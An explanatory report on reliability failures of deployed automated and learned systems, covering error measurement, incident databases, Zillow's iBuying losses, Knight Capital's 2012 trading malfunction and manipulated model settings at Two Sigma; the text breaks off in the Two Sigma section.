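# Failures of deployed AI in finance, medicine and the military, and what they teach about reliability

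## What counts as a failure, and how reliability is measured

Reliability is the ability of a system to keep delivering correct service. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because banks, hospitals and armed forces use automated systems to set prices, watch patients and pick out targets, and errors there lose money, harm health or kill people. Some of these systems have failed in real use. The property company Zillow bought houses based on a price forecast. A hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed most cases. An outdated record passed every check before a military strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

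Most of the systems in this report use machine learning, so their behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Knight Capital's order router, the Patriot missile system and Bank of America's transaction monitoring follow fixed rules. They are useful comparisons because a careless change or a bad input can do the same damage whether or not the software uses machine learning.

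### Faults, failures and layers of checks

A fault is a defect in a system, in its data or in the way people use it, and a failure is the harmful behaviour that follows when the defect matters. For example, a car's fuel gauge might stick at a quarter full. An owner who fills up every Sunday may drive for a year without noticing this fault. The failure happens when she trusts the gauge on a longer trip and runs out of fuel on the motorway.

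In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) place errors between faults and failures. An error is the part of a system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and many errors never reach the outside of the system, so a long run without accidents is weak evidence that a system has no faults. The paper also recognizes that a system can fail either by departing from its specification, the account of what it should do, or by meeting a specification that described the job badly.

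No complex system is free of faults, so engineers work with failure rates. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, equivalent to taking one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Current software requirements and validation techniques allow critical subsystems to reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent. The first rate counts failures in operation and the second counts misclassified pictures, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units. The National Academies conclude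 that statistical learning alone cannot realistically close it, so designers have to plan around a component that is often wrong.

The usual way to make a system more reliable is to add checks, but an extra check helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of errors. If they miss errors independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 error in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same record, and miss an error exactly when that record is wrong, any error that gets past one gets past the others. Then 1 error in 10 still gets through, and the two extra checks cost money without catching anything more. A car's low-fuel warning light would be a check of this sort if it took its reading from the same stuck float as the fuel gauge.

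Real checks mostly fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a little dependence lets many more errors through. Suppose the three checks still each miss 10 percent of errors, but 1 percent of all errors get past all three because of a shared input, and the checks handle the rest independently. About 1.07 percent of errors then get through, nearly eleven times the rate for fully independent checks. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness only lowers this to 1.01 percent.

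Engineers call it common-cause failure when several checks fail together because they all depend on the same faulty input or assumption. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) warns that analysts who neglect such dependencies may underestimate risk, and that the shared cause can lie outside the equipment, for instance in a poor maintenance process. People have put considerable effort into trying to show that a failure at a nuclear plant was a one-off, often by testing the backup equipment successfully afterwards. The Commission does not lower its estimate of common-cause failure after a successful test, because the process that damaged the first machine may still be in place even if the backup worked that day.

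A human reviewer is an independent check on a machine only if the reviewer has information the machine lacked and is willing to act on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make people doubt it, makes reviewers less willing to do so. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, describes an experiment in which a robot escorted 42 people in a staged fire emergency. The robot passed obvious exits and got lost, and 37 of the 42 kept following it. A staged fire is quite different from work in a hospital ward or a command post, so that figure cannot be applied to those settings.

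Other safeguards govern how a system goes into use and how it stops. Change control requires people to review, test and record every change to a live system, and to keep a way of reversing it. Silent running means running a system on live data without showing or acting on its output, to measure its performance before it goes into use. A kill switch is a way, set up in advance, to stop an automated system immediately.

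### What learned models add

Engineers can check a conventional component's program against a written specification, but a learned component has examples instead. In supervised learning, developers give an algorithm many cases, each with a label that records the outcome the model should predict. The algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, to reduce the difference between predictions and labels. The National Academies write that the data are in effect the specification. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Developers have to assume that the model behaves smoothly between examples, so that an input between two training cases gets a response between their labels, but some algorithms make that hard to ensure.

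A model can also fit its examples for the wrong reason. One system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background. It would do well on any test set in which bears were also usually photographed in snow, so the test would not reveal the fault.

Labels can cause problems either because an annotator made a mistake or because they accurately record the wrong thing. For example, a hospital may want to know who is ill, but its database may record what each patient cost. A model trained on that data can meet its specification by predicting cost very well and still fail to identify who is ill. One health risk score failed this way. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the extra records would also have been labeled with cost.

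Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may leave out conditions that occur in practice, such as a stop sign in a snowstorm. Developers may have trained the model on simulations, which differ from real conditions. Or the mix of cases may change. Learning algorithms keep the overall error rate low by accepting more errors on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital can face distribution shift when it is used on military veterans or in a rural clinic. Studies have also found that some models lose accuracy on scans from MRI machines other than those used in training.

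Drone racing shows how small a change can erase an AI system's advantage. A drone controlled by a learned policy beat the Swiss champion by half a second, according to the National Academies. When the organisers altered the track slightly, the human pilots won easily.

Models are also poor at detecting that an input is unfamiliar. A neural network learns to represent only the differences its training task required, so a new kind of object that differs in some other way may be mistaken for a known one. Developers can add a separate detector for novel inputs, but its measured accuracy holds only if the novel inputs they tested resemble those that appear later, which nobody can check before the system is in use. For the same reason, a good result on the developer's own data is weaker evidence than external validation, which means testing a model on people, places or periods that were not used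 to build it, preferably by someone other than its maker.

### Measuring a model's errors

A hypothetical screening system tests 10,000 people for a disease that affects 1 percent of people. It flags 90 percent of those who have the disease (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 percent of healthy people unflagged (its specificity).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
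| Healthy | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The system finds 90 of the 100 ill people, but it also raises 990 false alarms because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8 percent. A nurse who answers every alarm will find eleven healthy people for each ill one, and may reasonably start to answer more slowly.

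The same system's alarms are correct much more often where the disease is more common. If 10 percent of the 10,000 people are ill, it raises 900 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so the positive predictive value is 50 percent. Accuracy, the share of all people whom the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide in either setting. The system is 90 percent accurate in the original example, but a device that never raised an alarm would be 99 percent accurate.

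Many models produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but also causes more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers often quote the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The screening system has only two possible outputs, alarm and no alarm, so ties are common, and by convention a tie counts as half. The probability that a random ill person gets an alarm and a random healthy one does not is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that both get the same output is 0.18, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. For the same system, a vendor could correctly quote an AUC of 0.90 and a hospital could correctly report that only 8 percent of alarms are real.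 The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, which affects how many false alarms a nurse must handle for each real case.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of a thousand predictions, about 990 of them should come true. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score of a calibrated model would leave the AUC unchanged but make the stated probabilities wrong. The National Academies add that calibration always depends on an assumed distribution of cases in use. A well-calibrated model can therefore become overconfident when that distribution shifts, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

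None of these figures measures harm. MITRE argues that developers should judge a system first by its effect on people, then by its accuracy or false-alarm rate. In the screening example, that would mean asking what happened to the ten people who got no alarm, and whether a doctor would have found the ninety anyway.

### What published failures can establish

The evidence differs by sector. In finance, much of it comes from regulators' orders, which can draw on a firm's internal records but concern a breach of the rules and need not describe how the system performed on ordinary days. Medicine has peer-reviewed studies that count patients and so can give an actual rate, though often for only a few hospitals. Accounts of military systems often rely on what anonymous officials tell journalists about classified programmes. Outsiders cannot check those figures, so an accuracy of 90 percent reported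 by an unnamed officer is weaker evidence than the same figure from a hospital study.

Several organisations also collect failures across sectors. The best known collection, the AI Incident Database, catalogues events in which AI systems harmed people or society (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a raw count depends on how much people use a system, how often each use does harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The database's counts therefore can't be used on their own to calculate failure rates or compare systems.

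An incident database built from press reports can list more incidents for the safer of two systems. In a hypothetical example, one system handles a million cases and harms 1 person in 10,000, while another handles 10,000 cases and harms 1 in 100. Each harms 100 people. If the press reports half of the first system's harms and a tenth of the second's, the database holds 50 incidents for the first and 10 for the second, although the second harms people at 100 times the rate.

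The reporting is also lopsided. The AI Incident Database relies on public media reports, so its totals are probably too low, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, and the totals for past years keep changing. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that its news-based collection probably covers only a subset of events. Large English-speaking companies are over-represented, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Harm that builds up slowly seldom appears because there is no single event to report, and people may hide unsanctioned use of AI at work, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out. Companies could fill in some of the detail, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents, found very few official responses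 on record. Legal duties to report are narrow so far, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the European authorities that receive such reports have no mandate to pool or publish them.

Failure counts also depend on whether they count database entries or individual harms, because a single entry can cover a great many conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, three of which described safety tests. They estimated that the harms behind those entries rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

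Even in carefully checked records, the share of failures that involve real harm depends on how the incidents were collected. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 checked records of failures and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. Of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24 percent involved real harm, and leaving out the ten largest sources raised that share to 40 percent. The share was 54 percent for fully autonomous systems and 8 percent for assistants, but the two groups of records came to light in different ways, so Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the difference to autonomy.

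Such collections supply a lower limit on the amount of harm and evidence that a given kind of failure is possible. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all uses, including those that went well and those where somebody caught the error in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting that count from the audit data of the organisations that run the systems. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is a mature confidential channel for near misses, but NASA states that the reports cannot show how often such events happen.

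## Zillow Offers: buying houses on a price forecast

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States, and between 2018 and 2021 it also bought and resold houses through a unit called Zillow Offers. Homeowners could request a cash offer. If they accepted, Zillow bought the house, repaired it and put it back on the market, aiming to profit from the fee it charged the homeowner. The industry calls this iBuying, short for "instant buying". Homeowners got a quick and certain sale, and Zillow hoped to make a small profit on each of tens of thousands of houses.

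### Today's value and the resale price

Zillow already had a well-known valuation model, the Zestimate, which estimates a home's current value from sales records, tax assessments, location, size and similar data. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives the model's median error as 2.65 percent for homes listed for sale and 7.26 percent for homes off the market. Listed homes are easier to value because the asking price strongly indicates the sale price. Zillow Offers mostly needed estimates for off-market homes, since few people who have already hired an agent seek an instant offer. On a $300,000 house, an error of 7.26 percent is about $22,000, and half of off-market estimates miss by a larger percentage. The investment firm Deepwater Asset Management calculated that 39 percent of off-market Zestimates missed the eventual sale price by more than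 10 percent.

Even a perfect Zestimate of a house's current value would not have been enough, because Zillow had to renovate the house and find a buyer before reselling it. The business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, as chief executive Rich Barton acknowledged in remarks quoted by Fortune (2021).

In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises how Zillow set its offers, according to investors who sued the company. A pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate and recommended a value. Other models then estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time, and Zillow based its initial offer on the results. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets, which removed the pricing expert from that step.

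A forecast can be badly wrong even if prices never fall. Suppose a buyer purchases a house worth $380,000 today, expecting prices to rise 1.5 percent a month for five months, to about $409,000. If prices rise by only 0.5 percent a month, the house sells for about $390,000, nearly $20,000 less than the buyer expected.

An error in forecasting the whole market's growth is also harder to survive than a mistake about one kitchen or one roof. If errors on individual houses are independent, average zero and have a typical size of $15,000, the average error over 10,000 houses shrinks to about $150 per house. A market-wide error does not average out because it affects every house in the same direction, so buying more houses increases the total loss.

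### The year 2021

Barton set a goal of $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years, and Zillow planned to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024. It sold only 5,337 homes in all of 2020, partly because it stopped buying for several months at the start of the pandemic.

Zillow (2021) said on its third-quarter earnings call that it had meant to keep the return on each home within 2 percent of breaking even. Barton described the aim as being a "market maker", a dealer who earns a steady fee on turnover without betting on prices. But in the second quarter of 2021 the average return was 5.76 percent, as house prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast.

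That profit also came from a forecasting error. Chief financial officer Allen Parker told analysts that Zillow, encouraged by its results early in the year, decided to buy homes faster while its forecasts were lagging behind rising prices. In June, Zillow updated the Zestimate to respond more quickly to market trends.

Price growth then slowed. In September, sellers cut the price of 14.7 percent of listed homes before finding a buyer, up from 7.9 percent in April, according to Zillow's October market report (Zillow, 2021). By then Zillow was buying homes at a record pace. It bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its borrowing under its credit lines, mostly to buy houses, rose from $987 million to $2.67 billion in three months (ZDNet, *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*).

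The collapse took about two weeks:

- On 17 October Bloomberg reported that Zillow would stop buying homes for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day and blamed a backlog of renovations and a shortage of labour.
- On 31 October the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was asking less than it had paid for many of its houses. A court summary of the report appears in papers that Zillow (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court.
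- On 1 November Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, which works out at $400,000 each.
- On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its workforce.

The backlog was real, but Zillow's October explanation didn't mention the prices it had paid for homes. Two weeks later the company took a $304 million write-down, reducing the recorded value of its homes, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for.

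### Which loss figure is right?

Reports of the loss range from $304 million to $881 million. Most of these figures are correct, but they measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $304 million | Write-down of houses, third quarter of 2021 |
| $381 million | Third-quarter loss of the Homes division before interest, tax and some other costs |
| $421.6 million | Third-quarter loss of the Homes division before tax |
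| $544–569 million | Write-downs for the third and fourth quarters together, as Zillow forecast them in November |
| $407.9 million | Write-downs actually recorded for the whole of 2021 |
| $881.5 million | Loss of the Homes division before tax, whole of 2021 |

The widely repeated figure of more than half a billion dollars in write-downs comes from the November forecast. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) still used it three months later, but the actual write-downs were smaller. Zillow had expected at least $240 million in fourth-quarter write-downs, but its *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) reports $93 million. The year's write-downs, together with $71.2 million for restructuring, $6.2 million for winding down loans and $4.9 million of accelerated depreciation, brought the charges booked in 2021 to about $490 million. The rest of the $881.5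 million loss came from running the business.

The shareholder letter also appears to misstate the total of the two quarters' write-downs. It gives $405 million, but $304 million and $93 million add up to $397 million. Zillow described the total as $160 million better than the midpoint of its forecast, which fits $397 million but not $405 million.

Estimates of the job losses also vary, because reports applied the 25 percent cut to different headcounts. RealTrends (2021) estimated about 1,605 lost jobs, based on 6,420 employees at the end of June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put the workforce at roughly 8,000 at the end of September, which gives the more common figure of 2,000.

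The average return per house is the most useful measure of how well Zillow priced homes. In the fourth quarter it sold 8,353 homes and lost an average of $24,738 on each before interest, or 6.19 percent of revenue. The average return had fallen by almost 12 percentage points since the second quarter, though Zillow had designed the business to keep it within 2 points of zero.

### Sellers accept the offers that are too high

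Some of the difficulty in this business would remain even if house prices were stable, because a homeowner can refuse an offer and often knows more about her house than the buyer does. She knows about the damp in the basement and the noise from the road, and perhaps what a neighbour's house really sold for. She will accept an offer that is too high but go to an estate agent if it is too low.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, and the buyer's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $15,000. The buyer offers exactly its estimate, and the seller, who knows the true value, accepts only an offer above $300,000.

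Half of the estimates are too low, and sellers reject them, so the buyer gets only the houses it has overestimated. The upper half of a normal distribution averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the mean. The buyer therefore overpays by an average of 0.8 × $15,000 = $12,000 per house, even though its estimates are unbiased.

Lowering offers helps less than one might expect. If the buyer takes $15,000 off every estimate, only about 16 percent of sellers accept, those whose houses it has overvalued by more than $15,000. It still overpays them by about $7,900 on average. As long as sellers insist on the full value, no discount makes the purchases profitable. A fee has the same effect as a discount, because a sensible seller subtracts it from the offer before deciding.

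The business is possible because some sellers will take less than full value in return for speed and certainty. Suppose every seller would give up $15,000 for this, and the buyer sets its fee at $15,000. Half of the sellers accept again, and their houses are again overvalued by $12,000 on average. The buyer expected to earn $15,000 per house but earns only $3,000, before repairs and sales commissions. If the standard deviation of its errors doubles to $30,000, the average overvaluation doubles to $24,000, and with the same fee the buyer loses an average of $9,000 per house.

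Real sellers are less well informed than this, and many accept or refuse for reasons unrelated to price, so the true effect is smaller. They also can't foresee the housing market in six months, so selection depends mainly on the condition of the house and the offers they could get elsewhere. But Zillow's customers were selective, and only about 10 percent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to the company. Barton saw this mainly as a commercial problem, since the other 90 percent went away disappointed. It also meant that the houses Zillow bought could be quite different from the full set it had valued.

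Published accuracy figures can't reveal this effect. The Zestimate's median error covers homes in general, both overestimated and underestimated, while the homes Zillow Offers bought were disproportionately ones it had overvalued. Testing on past sales wouldn't have revealed the effect either. Barton told analysts that Zillow had tested its forecasts on historical data and in many simulations. But the sellers in old sales records had never had the chance to turn down a Zillow offer. A better check would compare the errors on houses the company bought with the errors on houses whose owners refused its offer and later sold elsewhere. If the first group is overvalued and the second is not, sellers are mainly accepting the offers that are too high.

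The news site Mind Matters (2021) made much the same argument shortly after the closure, blaming algorithms that could not take in everything homeowners and estate agents know. Selection probably cost Zillow money, but it cannot explain the timing of the losses. Sellers were just as free to refuse in the second quarter, when Zillow made an unusually large profit, so something else must have changed over the summer.

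### An unpredictable market, or managers who bid too high?

Barton said that nobody could have forecast prices well enough. In three and a half years, the company had been through a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. Its forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by more than it had modeled as possible. The models had been trained on data from a calmer market, so this was a case of distribution shift.

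Decent evidence supports this view. Zillow underestimated prices in the spring and overestimated them in the summer, which is hard to explain by a permanent bias. In November it was too pessimistic, expecting fourth-quarter write-downs more than twice as large as the ones it eventually recorded. Two weeks after the closure, it raised its forecast of national price growth over the next 12 months from 11.7 to 13.6 percent (Lambert, *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook*, 2021). Such frequent revisions were a good reason for Zillow not to borrow billions on the basis of its forecasts.

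However, the same revision fits poorly with Barton's account, because a slowdown after a record boom is not especially unusual. House prices in late 2021 were still rising, and Zillow expected them to keep rising strongly. Asked about this on the earnings call, Parker said the market remained strong but the rate of increase had fallen sharply.

Barton also said that Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets, but he thought it could not solve the problem of how much capital the business needed. Zillow believed the business would be consistently profitable only at a much larger scale, and Barton spoke of a company 10 or 20 times the size. At 10 times the size, a write-down like the third quarter's would have been about $3 billion, nearly all of the $3.2 billion Zillow held in cash and investments. By this argument, closing the unit was reasonable even if the forecasts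 were about to improve.

The competing explanation puts more of the blame on managers. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024), a teaching case in the *Journal of Information Systems Education*, argues that the limits of the pricing model only partly explain the failure. In their account, Zillow put very fast growth ahead of profit, and the operational changes that followed upset the balance between what the model predicted and what the company paid.

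According to the investors' complaint, Zillow was missing its purchase targets in early 2021 and started a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up with its rivals. Managers added "overlays" to the prices reached by the algorithm and the pricing analysts, raising offers by an average of 4 to 8 percent across all markets between about the start of June and August. (A later court summary puts the increase at up to 7 percent.) Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, and Zillow told shareholders that this was due to better pricing models and stronger demand.

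The selection example shows why such an overlay would be both attractive and dangerous. The buyer with a $15,000 fee wins half of the sellers and keeps $3,000 on each house. If that buyer adds 6 percent, or $18,000, to every offer, about 88 percent of sellers accept. Purchases rise by three-quarters, but the $3,000 margin becomes a loss of about $6,300 per house. For the first few months managers would see only the rise in purchases, because the losses appear when the houses are sold. They could not tell from the number of purchases alone whether customers liked the service or the company was overpaying.

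According to the complaint, the overlays also contributed to the backlog. Zillow had paid more for the houses, so it allegedly tried to save money by doing less renovation and paying contractors lower rates, and contractors began to refuse the work. Zillow then held unfinished houses for longer, so its price forecast had to cover a longer period just as price growth was slowing.

These claims are allegations, drawn partly from former employees. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington let most of the case go ahead in 2022, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the allegations are true. Zillow does seem to concede that overlays existed. It argued on appeal that it did not reveal its use of manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period covered by the suit. The dispute is over whether Zillow misled its investors, and perhaps over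 how large the overlays were. In September 2025 the appeal court ruled that the investors could sue as a group, and Zillow then took that question to the Supreme Court. A judge has set the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

If the alleged figures are right, the overlays were large enough to account for most of the losses. They raised offers by 4 to 8 percent, and Zillow lost 6.19 percent on the average home it sold in the fourth quarter. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some of those homes were bought before or after the overlays, and a higher offer also changes which sellers accept. The two explanations are more compatible than either side suggests. Forecasts lagged behind the boom, so offers were too low to win enough houses. Managers then raised the offers to meet their targets, and the boom faded before Zillow could resell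 the houses.

An outside study of Zillow's purchases can't show whether any overpayment came from the model or from a manager. Fortune (2021) reported that Bank of America had examined more than 300 homes that Zillow was selling. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied that the homes had appreciated 27 percent a year since their previous sale, compared with a citywide average of 6 percent a year over five years. The gap suggests that Zillow overpaid, but it would also be wide if many of the homes had last sold shortly before the boom.

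### Other buyers in the same market

Zillow's rivals mostly did better in 2021, which suggests that the market itself was not the problem. Shortly before Zillow closed its unit, Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, was listing homes in Atlanta for 6.5 percent more than it had paid, while Zillow was listing them for 1.3 percent more. Opendoor's margins in Phoenix had also shrunk, but it was still selling houses there for more than it paid. Offerpad, a smaller competitor, took no comparable write-down that year. Both companies had entered the business several years before Zillow and were not trying to catch up with anyone.

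Some competitors also kept people more involved in pricing. The Real Deal's *Hubris vs machines vs humans* (2021) describes how Redfin, which ran a similar service, left parts of the valuation to staff because it thought people were better at them. Orchard, which lends to homeowners against their old house and manages its sale, relied on its automated valuation for about 70 percent of the process and brought in people when there were too few comparable sales. Its chief executive, Court Cunningham, argued that the system has to distinguish high-confidence valuations from low-confidence ones. This is sound advice as long as the confidence stays well calibrated when the market changes. Human judgement is no guarantee either, because at Zillow, if the complaint is right, it was people who raised the offers.

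The rivals' advantage ended in 2022, when mortgage rates rose steeply and house prices fell in many of the cities where iBuyers were most active. Opendoor lost more that year than Zillow's Homes division had lost in 2021, and Redfin closed its home-buying unit that autumn. Zillow's managers probably made 2021 much worse than it had to be, but Barton's view that the business carried a large and recurring price risk looks stronger after 2022. Opendoor and Offerpad were still buying houses in 2025. Zillow kept the Zestimate and told shareholders that its future services for sellers would not require it to own the houses.

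## Knight Capital and Two Sigma: unchecked changes to live trading systems

According to the investors' complaint, Zillow's managers raised the offers its pricing system produced. At the stockbroker Knight Capital and the investment firm Two Sigma, employees changed the trading system itself, and nobody checked the changes. Knight lost more than $460 million in one morning. The changes at Two Sigma were in effect for 21 months, costing some clients about $165 million and earning others more than $400 million.

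### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, the rule-based comparison in this section, accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them wherever shares were available. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in a settled order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

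SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it introduced the fault by moving the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg. From then on, if anything started Power Peg, it would keep sending orders even after the parent order was complete.

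In 2012 Knight wrote code to take part in a trading programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order. The flag sent an order into the new programme if the server had the new code, but started Power Peg if the server still had the old code. So the design was safe only if every server had the new code.

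Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. Installing software in stages normally helps catch mistakes early, but the missing code probably had no visible effect until the exchange's programme opened on 1 August.

The first signs came at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. As SMARS processed some customers' orders for early trading, another Knight system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

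When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 small retail orders and kept sending child orders for them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million shares per retail order.

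Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended shareholdings in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back. Because the two positions were nearly equal, a general rise or fall in the market would have caused gains on one that largely offset losses on the other. Most of the loss probably came from Knight's own effect on prices, since it bought at prices it had pushed up, sold at prices it had pushed down, and then had to reverse those trades. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

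Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because incoming orders with the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too. Good change control would have included a tested procedure for reversing the update that also turned off the flag or stopped the incoming orders.

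### Why Knight's limits did not stop the trading

Most of Knight's controls examined orders before they reached SMARS. None compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check that would have shown the problem almost immediately. A price cap covered some child orders, but it did not apply to opening-auction orders that Knight received before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

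Knight's systems put trades they could not match to an unfilled order into a holding account with a $2 million limit. Knight's total unwanted position grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, fast enough to exceed $2 million in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on a person watching a screen. The tool didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

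An automatic limit could have held Knight's loss to roughly $7 million. Suppose its software had blocked all new orders once the unwanted position reached $100 million, which would have taken about 40 seconds at the average pace. Knight eventually lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, and the estimate applies that same rate to $100 million. The loss might have been even lower, because smaller trades move prices less.

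US rules already required such a limit. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires brokers with access to the exchanges to have controls that block orders exceeding a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block erroneous orders, such as those that have an implausible price or size or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

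Knight had assessed itself against the rule and concluded that it complied. The assessment mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, a weaker statement than the rule requires. He had not noticed the difference, and eight senior employees had signed similar wording.

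Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data for a weekend exercise and mistakenly kept using it when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that desk's system and added a line about test data to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court has tested them. It also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it released software, how it responded to incidents and whether its capital limits could block orders automatically. Knight was no longer an independent company by then, because its parent had merged with a rival, GETCO, 11 months after the failure.

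### What the settings at Two Sigma controlled

Two Sigma is a quantitative investment firm, meaning it relies on computer models to decide what to buy and sell. It manages about $85 billion, according to the Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars*. Researchers called modellers use data to build models that forecast the prices of shares and other investments, and the firm trades on those forecasts for its clients. The case centred on these learned models, but the fault lay in settings that people could edit by hand.

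When a firm combines many forecasts, a new model that predicts the same price movements as the existing ones adds no information, but it can still make the firm bet more heavily. The SEC's January 2025 order describes decorrelation parameters, settings that controlled how closely a model's forecasts could follow those of other models.

The effect is easy to see in a simplified version. Suppose Two Sigma's existing models produce a forecast E. A new model produces E + N, where N is the part that the others do not predict. A decorrelation parameter d, between 0 and 1, removes some or all of the overlap, leaving (1 − d)E + N. The firm adds this to its existing forecast and trades on the total:

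(2 − d)E + N

When d is 1, each idea counts once. If someone changes d to 0, the firm bets twice as much on E as it intended. The new model also looks better than it is, because its record includes the successes of the older models. Its author could earn a bonus for forecasts that other people's models had already made.

The SEC gives a similar account in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), which announces its civil case against the modeller, Jian Wu. It alleges that Wu told Two Sigma his models produced unique forecasts when his changes had made them effectively copy other models. As a result, Two Sigma allegedly traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended.

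ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that Two Sigma staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database holding the parameters of some trading models. Someone could change how a model behaved after it had passed review and gone into use by editing a number in the database. Two Sigma had no reliable way to ensure that it was still trading on the version its reviewers had approved.

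### Four years of open access

The vulnerability outlasted several chances to close it:

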